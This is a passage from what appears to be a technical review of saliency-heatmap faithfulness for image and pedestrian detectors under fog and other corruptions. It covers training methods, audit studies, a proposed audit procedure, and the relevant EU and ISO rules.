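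Bhusal and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels and found that the smoothed networks' heatmaps were mostly about as faithful as those of the adversarially trained networks. They used clean images, so the test doesn't show whether the evidence the networks rely on changes less under noise or only their gradients do.

### Training on the order of the evidence

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the network using its outputs on partly hidden images. The method first divides a training image into 16 regions. Starting from a black image, it reveals one region at a time, choosing the one that most improves a combined score. This score is high when the visible regions support the predicted class with confidence and the rest of the image does not. The search stops when the class score from the visible regions alone reaches 0.7, and it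 produces an ordered list of regions.

The software then flips, rotates or otherwise transforms the image. The same regions, in their new positions, should win in the same order. If q is the combined score after revealing a region, the ranking term is

loss = average of max(0, q(other region) − q(expected region) + margin)

Another term requires the complete list to reach 0.7 in the transformed image too. The method applies both terms only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a compact set of regions. The loss depends on the network's output for partly hidden images, so changing only how the heatmap looks can't reduce it.

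An ablation compares training with and without the ranking term. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| | Clean | Weather | Blur | Digital | Noise | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ranking term | 82.20 | 59.96 | 57.55 | 65.58 | 45.46 | 64.16 |
| With ranking term | 82.18 | 60.21 | 57.64 | 65.93 | 53.12 | 65.65 |

Accuracy rose by 7.7 percentage points under noise but by only 0.25 under weather. The corruption groups match those of ImageNet-C, so "weather" probably excludes rain. The paper does not specify which model or dataset the ablation used. The clean accuracy suggests the transformer ViT-B/16 on the full ImageNet, since ordinary fine-tuning of that model gave 82.15. Both networks in the comparison had the rest of the new training, so the gain does not measure improvement over a network with none of it. It is unclear why learning from transformed images should help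 so much with noise and hardly at all with blur, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

The full method lowered the original ViT-B/16's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 40.86 to 38.75. CGC, an earlier method that trains gradient-based heatmaps to agree, reached 38.98 in the same tests. The search for more faithful evidence therefore added little robustness to corruption.

The heatmaps improved most when Jiao and colleagues measured them with the same search they had used in training. On ViT-B/16, the share of the selected area inside the object's box rose from 55 to 68 per cent. With Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method not used in training, a similar measure rose only from 74 to 75 per cent, though on the larger ViT-L/16 it rose from 45 to 51. The preprint still contains drafting notes, and it gives three different sizes (24, 31 and 37 per cent of the image) for the selected area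 of what appears to be the same network.

All three sizes are well below the untreated network's 55 per cent, so the trained network needs less of the image to reach its answer. This does not necessarily make it safer, because it has less to fall back on if rain covers the few regions it uses. Yang and colleagues found that planners made larger errors when their heatmaps were concentrated.

An engineer could adapt the training to weather by using synthetic fog in place of rotation. The pedestrian would stay on the same pixels, and the ranking term would penalize changes in her place in the heatmap's ranking. Jiao and colleagues don't test this. Their training takes 5.4 hours per pass through ImageNet, about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

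### Training the heatmap to match the clean one

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, treat the clean heatmap as the right answer. Their method, which they first released as a preprint in 2020, begins with an ordinary network that has learned from clean images. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the correct class for each image. A new network then receives corrupted versions of the images and learns three tasks: to name the class, to match the clean heatmap, and to estimate the strength of the corruption. Its loss is a weighted sum:

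loss = class error + ω₁ · heatmap error + ω₂ · strength error

The heatmap error is the mean squared difference between the new heatmap and the clean one. Grad-CAM still computes the new heatmap from the new network's own feature maps and gradients. The software builds the Grad-CAM calculation into the network as extra layers, so that training can adjust the weights to reduce the heatmap error.

Zhang and colleagues ran five simulation studies. Three used blurred images, for object recognition, activity recognition with wearable cameras, and image captioning. Of the other two, one shifted the colour temperature and one blended daytime photographs of outdoor scenes with night-time ones. The researchers measured the correlation between the heatmaps for the altered and clean images, which they call "CAM Faithfulness", although it measures stability.

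The correlation fell as the corruption increased, but least for the networks trained with the heatmap task. In the wearable-camera study, ordinary fine-tuning on blurred images raised the correlation by less than 44 per cent over a network with no fine-tuning, while Debiased-CAM raised it by up to 229 per cent. The networks also became better at their main task. For captions, the correlation rose by up to 224 per cent but remained low. With shifted colours, fine-tuning without the heatmap task gave a lower correlation than no fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested fog, snow and frost only in pilot studies, where these corruptions moved the heatmaps moderately.

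In the first of two user studies, 32 participants marked the important parts of ten clear photographs and then rated three heatmaps for each. For blurred images, the clean network's heatmap averaged 7.8 out of 10, while Debiased-CAM's averaged 6.0 to 7.2 and the untreated network's 3.1 to 5.0, depending on the blur. The heatmaps that participants preferred also matched their own markings more closely.

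In the second study, 155 participants tried to identify the object in a photograph using a label and a heatmap. Under weak blur, they chose the wrong label in 18.2 per cent of trials with the untreated heatmap and 9.5 per cent with Debiased-CAM. However, the overall effect of heatmap type on correct answers had a p-value of 0.043, which did not meet the threshold of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues had set. Under strong blur, the choice of heatmap made no clear difference to accuracy, but participants still rated Debiased-CAM as more helpful.

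The design also favours the method. Zhang and colleagues chose photographs whose heatmap matched the label when the image was clean and was visibly wrong when it was strongly blurred. They always showed the heatmap for the correct label, even when the network may have misclassified the blurred image. The second study therefore tests whether a heatmap can point people to an object in a blurred photograph. An auditor needs to know whether the heatmap would help them notice that the network is wrong, which the study could only have tested by including wrong labels.

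### Does the network use what its new heatmap shows?

Training a network to match the clean heatmap can put heat on an object that the network doesn't use. For example, suppose a feature map has one cell on a pedestrian and one on the road, and the score is twice the road cell's activation. The gradient is 0 for the pedestrian cell and 2 for the road cell, and Grad-CAM averages these to give the whole map a weight of 1. If the activations in fog are 1 for the pedestrian and 3 for the road, the pedestrian gets 25 per cent of the heat. If training raises the pedestrian cell's activation to 9, that share rises to 75 per cent. The score is still 6, and it stays the same if the pedestrian disappears.

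Most of the studies used Inception v3, which in its usual form has the same kind of final layers as ResNet-50, so this problem does not arise there. But the high value in the pedestrian's cell could still come from the road, because each cell's value depends on a large part of the image.

Zhang and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. They accept that the shifted heatmaps of the untreated networks "truly reflect the model reasoning", and they justify the new ones as closer to what people expect. Their closest reply is that performance on the main task improved, which they take as a sign that the network can recognize objects despite the blur. The heatmap task probably did teach the network something useful, since finding a fish in a blurred photograph requires some information about where it is. But that information could come from the man holding the fish, and higher accuracy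 doesn't rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also warn of the same risk in another setting, where somebody could retrain an unfair model's explanations to make it appear fair.

Heatmaps may match even when the network uses different evidence. Jiao and colleagues argue this about CGC and a related method, GC, which both train gradient-based heatmaps to be consistent. They used their region search to compare the evidence before and after flipping an image, and found that neither method made it more consistent on ViT-B/16. The overlap score was 0.14 for the untreated network, 0.14 for GC and 0.13 for CGC. An independent test would be more convincing, because the search is also the basis of their own method and they had replaced Grad-CAM with Grad-ECLIP in both rival methods.

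DRE, a 2023 method that trains for consistent explanations when the type of image changes, made ViT-B/16 less robust in these tests, raising its mean corruption error from 40.86 to 49.68. GC and CGC lowered the error, so training for consistent heatmaps doesn't reliably make a network more or less robust.

A removal test on the corrupted images would show whether the network uses the object, but none of the five simulation studies of Debiased-CAM includes one. Suppose detector B is trained this way and the pedestrian's share of the heatmap in fog returns from 12 to 55 per cent. If removing her from the foggy image now lowers the score by two thirds, the training has restored the detector's reliance on her. If the score still falls by only 5 per cent, and removing the road markings instead shows that the pedestrian alone isn't enough to maintain the score, the training has corrected the heatmap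 without restoring that reliance.

The comparison should include several networks trained on the same foggy images without the heatmap task, because foggy training images alone might restore the network's reliance on the pedestrian. The engineer should then remove the pedestrian from the image and recompute the heatmap for the same target score. If the heat stays on the empty kerb, the network has learned where pedestrians usually stand.

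## What can an auditor use heatmaps for in poor conditions?

Heatmaps can help an auditor choose which foggy images to test, but they can't establish on their own what a detector relies on. How badly they mislead depends on what the auditor wants to claim. An auditor of a pedestrian detector is likely to make four claims: that it relies on the pedestrian, that it does not rely on something it should ignore, that it will keep behaving this way in fog, and that a specific factor caused a particular missed detection.

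### Four claims about a detector

Heat on the pedestrian is some evidence that the detector uses her, but a lack of heat is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In fog, only 12 per cent of the heat in detector A's heatmap fell on her, yet the detector's score dropped by two thirds when she was no longer in the image. An auditor who trusted the heatmap would reject a sound detector, and the manufacturer might then replace it with one that has tidier heatmaps but misses more people.

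The claim that a detector does not use crossing markings is harder to support, because a heatmap can omit an object that the detector uses. Heat on the markings is a good reason to remove them and see whether the detections change. If the auditor treats a lack of heat as evidence that the markings don't matter, they could approve a detector that reports people at empty crossings. If a detector has learned that hazy pictures rarely contain pedestrians, a heatmap can't point to that cue either, because the haze is spread over the whole image.

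Clear-weather heatmaps can't show whether the detector will keep using the pedestrian in fog, so the auditor needs heatmaps of foggy images. These can also mislead. If the heatmap omits her when visibility drops to 300 metres, although the detector still uses her, the auditor may wrongly bar the car from conditions it could handle. If the network has been trained to reproduce its clear-air heatmaps in fog, the heatmap may still highlight her after the detector has stopped using her, and the auditor may approve the car for conditions it can't handle.

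A heatmap can suggest why a detector failed, but if it doesn't highlight the object that matters, an engineer may change the wrong part of the system. Suppose detector A's score for a pedestrian in dense fog drops to 0.45, below its threshold of 0.5, and the heat lies on the road markings. An engineer might retrain the detector on images with altered markings. If removing the markings from the foggy image leaves the score at 0.45, that retraining is unlikely to help. The pedestrian had lost contrast, and the detector probably needed foggy training images or support from another sensor, such as radar.

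A heatmap can also highlight the right object and still mislead an engineer about where to intervene. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) warns that a map may keep highlighting a cue after the cue's location is no longer enough to control the prediction, because the cue has entered the network's internal computation. Heatmaps can similarly mislead an engineer who is checking a repair. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) compares heatmaps from before and after an edit to show that a classifier no longer relies on a Firefox logo. But the later heatmaps would look the same if the classifier still relied on the logo and the heatmaps failed to highlight it.

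### Faults that researchers planted

An auditor can test whether heatmaps reveal faults by planting a known fault in a network. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) did this with trojans, which make a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the image. The study tested 16 attribution methods from a standard software library on images with triggers. It scored each heatmap by its average absolute difference per pixel from an ideal heatmap, which was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else.

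Most methods usually beat an edge detector, which outlines everything in the picture and ignores the network. But only occlusion consistently beat a blank map, and the other 15 methods lost to the blank map almost every time.

A blank map can have a lower average error than a heatmap that makes the trigger easy to see. Suppose the trigger covers 2 per cent of the image. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and correct elsewhere, so its average error is 0.02. A heatmap with 0.5 on the trigger and 0.02 everywhere else has a higher average error, about 0.03, even though the trigger is 25 times as bright as its surroundings. The benchmark therefore shows that most heatmaps outlined the trigger poorly, but not that a person would have missed it.

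Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can find a fault they don't already know about. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and name dog breeds. To make some networks faulty, they added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. When they added the same artefact to other images, the faulty networks switched to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, while the normal networks did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

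The table gives the structural similarity between each heatmap and an ideal one with heat only on the tag. All the images contain the tag, but only the faulty networks use it.

| Method | Bone age, faulty | Bone age, normal | Dog breeds, faulty | Dog breeds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
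| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the heatmaps matched the tag almost equally well whether or not the network used it. An auditor who looked for heat on the tag would have wrongly concluded that normal networks relied on it. The similarity measure may overstate the match, since the score also rises when a heatmap is dark in the same large areas as the ideal one. The methods did worst with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur is the artefact most like fog, because it changes a whole region rather than adding an object.

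In a user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without any warning about artefacts, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the normal network a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The heatmaps therefore raised some doubt about the faulty network but did not lead people to reject it. A warning did not change either heatmap median. Only TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the user names, led people to reject the faulty network, and only after a warning.

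*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents evidence that explanations contain a significant amount of information about whether a network relies on an artefact, even one that nobody has named in advance. This is compatible with the user study, because people may not recognise that information when they look at a heatmap. Auditors who have the training images could also search them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* links a prediction to regions of specific training images, and reports that this revealed patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed.

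### An audit of industrial inspection

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) checked the heatmaps of networks that sort semiconductor wafers by defect pattern. Each image is a 64-by-64-pixel map of working and faulty chips. They blackened the pixels from the hottest on the heatmap to the coolest and averaged the probability of the predicted class as they went. This average is called the deletion score. A heatmap with a low score counts as faithful, because blackening its hottest pixels soon removed what the network needed. Black is a natural replacement because it already represents the area outside the wafer.

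The study included two controls that every audit could copy. One blackened pixels in random order, and the other replaced each network's usual heatmap with one from RISE, the random-masking method. The study also repeated the main test by blurring pixels instead of blackening them. The table shows three of the four networks. Attention rollout, the heatmap method used for the transformer, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace which patches contribute to the output.

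| Network and usual method | Usual heatmap | Random order | RISE | Usual heatmap, blur filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ViT-Tiny with attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM was no better than random order. ResNet-18's example heatmaps for all nine classes had nearly the same bright blob in the upper left corner, wherever the defect was. The heatmaps were still stable under slight rotations, shifts and noise, with an average similarity of 0.83 for ResNet-18 and 0.89 for DenseNet-121, so an auditor who measured only stability would have approved them.

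The small image size probably explains part of this failure. The standard versions of both networks shrink a 64-pixel image to 2 by 2 cells at the layer Grad-CAM uses, so the heatmap can show little more than a quadrant. Jia and colleagues give two likely reasons, coarse resolution and the indirect way Grad-CAM analyses a network. In a smaller study of product photographs 256 pixels wide, where the grid would be 8 by 8, Grad-CAM scored far better than RISE on ResNet-18 (0.413 against 0.886).

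RISE had an advantage on the wafers because it builds its heatmaps by blackening parts of the image, which is also how the test measures them. The published blur results don't include RISE, so they can't show how much of its lead would remain. For the usual heatmaps, blur reversed the ranking, moving the transformer from clearly the best of the three to slightly the worst. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a property of the combination of model, attribution method and filling, not of the method alone.

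In the product photographs, the transformer's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects but had the worst deletion score of the four usual methods. An auditor who chose the most plausible heatmaps would therefore have chosen the least faithful ones, as measured by deletion score. The study did not include weather or heavy noise, but its random-order control would work just as well on foggy images.

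### Weak detections can make heatmaps look more faithful

Fog lowers detection scores, and this alone can improve a heatmap's deletion score. Suppose a heatmap is equally good in clear air and in fog, and deleting its hottest pixels leaves a quarter of the detector's original score on average. If the original score is 0.8 in clear air and 0.4 in fog, the deletion scores are 0.2 and 0.1. The heatmap in fog looks twice as faithful only because the original score was lower.

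In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) found this effect in a YOLO detector on two sets of driving videos, PIE and JAAD. He made D-RISE heatmaps for 300 pedestrians from each set and divided each group into thirds by the detector's confidence. The last column is calculated from his averages.

| Pedestrians | Average detection score | Deletion score | Deletion score ÷ detection score |
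|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low confidence | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low confidence | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

The raw deletion scores suggest that the heatmaps are most faithful for the pedestrians the detector is least sure about, but most of that trend disappears when the scores are divided by the detection score. Division becomes unstable for very weak detections, so Florez-Zela instead compared pedestrians with similar detection scores. For detection scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the deletion score was still 0.034 to 0.048 higher on PIE, so the heatmaps there were less faithful by this measure. He recommends checking explanation quality separately in each setting where a car will operate before using heatmaps as safety evidence.

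The remaining gap may come from the detector rather than the heatmaps. If the detector can recognise pedestrians in PIE from smaller fragments, its score will fall more slowly whichever pixels are deleted first. Deleting pixels in random order, as Jia and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations. Florez-Zela compared datasets rather than weather conditions, but an auditor comparing clear and foggy images needs the same matching.

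### Choosing which images to test

The best reason to use heatmaps is that they take little work to produce. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass per image, whereas a removal test needs several realistic fillings and someone to check them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge attribution useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient alone when a safety question requires an explanation of the internal computation. An auditor can often assess the four claims here without such an explanation, because a removal test shows directly whether the output depends on the pedestrian.

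Suppose an auditor has 10,000 foggy images, and in 200 of them the detector no longer uses the pedestrian. The auditor flags every image whose object share is at most half that of the clear version. This picks out 1,000 images, including 120 of the 200. By running removal tests on 500 of the flagged images, the auditor would find about 60 cases, compared with about 10 in 500 images chosen at random from the full set.

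These numbers are invented, and the real gain could be much smaller. The other 80 cases are among the 9,000 images that the heatmaps did not flag, so the auditor should also test a random sample of those. A sample of 300 would turn up about three cases, enough to show that the flags miss some. The auditor should also try selecting images by low confidence, which takes even less computation. If that finds as many cases, the auditor doesn't need heatmaps at this stage.

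### Estimating what fog contributed to a failure

Heatmaps are poorly suited to blaming a failure on fog, because fog covers the whole image. A more direct approach is to estimate how much the risk of failure would shrink without the fog. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, did this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For a corruption k, they define its contribution as

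Δₖ = risk with all present corruptions − risk with k removed

Measuring a corruption's effect on the risk of failure directly means running the robot many times with and without the corruption, but the method estimates it from a single image and the instruction. A trained network produces one list of numbers for the scene and a separate block of numbers for each known type of corruption. A second part predicts the risk of failure from all of these. To estimate the effect of removing fog, the software sets the fog block to zero, keeps the other numbers the same and predicts the risk again.

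The training data are robot runs, each labelled with the corruptions present and whether the run succeeded or failed. One training term pushes a corruption's block towards zero when that corruption is absent, so that a zero fog block, for example, comes to mean "no fog". Another term zeroes the block and pushes the resulting predicted risk towards the average risk in runs without that corruption.

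A real robot arm then had to put a cube in a bowl. The researchers dimmed the room almost to darkness or placed a distracting object on the table, and added synthetic fog or blur to the camera images. The last column gives scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model the researchers asked to rate how responsible each corruption was.

| Corruption | Measured contribution | Estimate | GPT-5.6 Sol |
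|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Distracting object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The estimates match the measurements almost exactly, but the measurements are rough because each condition had only 25 runs. If the robot failed in 14 of the 25 foggy runs, the 95 per cent interval for the true failure rate is about 0.37 to 0.73. The measured values also include the runs that trained the estimator, so the estimator could do well by learning the average for each condition. The comparison doesn't show whether the estimator is right about an individual image.

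The simulations had more data, with 2,500 runs for each of two robot models. For runs with several corruptions at once, the average error was 0.10 for OpenVLA and 0.06 for π0.5. Three general-purpose models had average errors between 0.24 and 0.31. They usually recognised the corruptions but overestimated the harm from those that looked bad and had little effect on that particular robot.

The simulations also included a case like the detector that accepts either a person or a crossing. With OpenVLA, bad lighting and a changed camera angle could each cause failure alone. When both were present, the estimated benefit was 0.04 for correcting the lighting, 0.19 for correcting the angle, and 0.86 for correcting both, close to the measured benefit of 0.85. An auditor who considered only one corruption at a time would have thought neither mattered much.

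An auditor of a pedestrian detector doesn't need such an estimate for synthetic fog, because the auditor can also run the detector on the clear version. The estimate would be more useful for real fog, where no clear version exists. The auditor would first need many labelled failures and successes, and the method covers only types of corruption in its training data. It could help with the claim about a failure's cause, but it couldn't replace removal tests for the other three claims because it can't show which object a detector uses.

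### An audit procedure

The following order keeps the auditor from choosing settings after seeing the results. No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence.

1. **Fix the target score and the method settings.** For a pedestrian, the target is the detection score for her box in the clear image. The auditor records the attribution method, its baseline or filling, the number of masks and the random seeds. Sarpong and Commey name five choices that define an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference image, the path from that reference to the real image, the range of altered images, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Before going further, the auditor checks that the heatmaps beat random order on clear images, with at least two fillings.

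2. **Sample conditions and severities.** Simple measurements can sort a large collection of images. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, uses average brightness and the share of dark pixels to find night scenes, a sharpness measure to find motion blur, and the height of the detected box to find distant pedestrians. The sample should include combinations, since *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found the greatest sensitivity when dense fog coincided with a low sun. It should also include real fog and rain, even though those images have no exact clear counterpart.

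3. **Separate changed predictions.** The auditor counts the pedestrians that the detector misses at each severity and reports them first. They are failures whatever the heatmaps look like. The remaining pairs go forward, along with the share of pairs kept.

4. **Compare with the clear heatmaps.** For each remaining pair, the auditor records the object share, the raw heat on the pedestrian and the target score. For a method with random steps, the auditor also repeats the run on the clear image with new seeds.

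5. **Run removal tests on the objects that matter for safety.** These tests cover the flagged images and a random sample of the others, with control regions and more than one filling. Where removing the pedestrian has little effect, the auditor also removes the place that has gained heat, first alone and then together with her.

6. **Report omissions with their uncertainty.** If 12 of 150 randomly chosen pedestrians are omitted objects, the rate is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 13 per cent. If none of the 150 is, the true rate could still be about 2 per cent. These intervals assume 150 different pedestrians, not 150 frames of the same few. The report should list separately the pedestrians that the detector no longer uses, because those are faults in the detector.

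### What laws and standards require

The three articles of the EU AI Act of 2024 closest to this subject apply to high-risk systems, and none of them requires heatmaps. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that describe their accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. Article 14 requires effective human oversight and mentions available interpretation tools, which could include heatmaps, as an aid to reading the output correctly. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors that arise from the system's surroundings. Detection rates in fog are more direct evidence of that than heatmaps are.

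These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they will have little direct effect on cars, because Article 2 excludes vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules from most of the Act, including Articles 13 to 15. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. A camera system that helps to manage road traffic could fall under the three articles directly.

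Two international documents apply more directly to car manufacturers. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera can't detect a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including risks from inadequate outputs. Neither document's published scope mentions heatmaps. A manufacturer could include heatmaps in its safety argument, but it would still have to show how the car behaves in fog.
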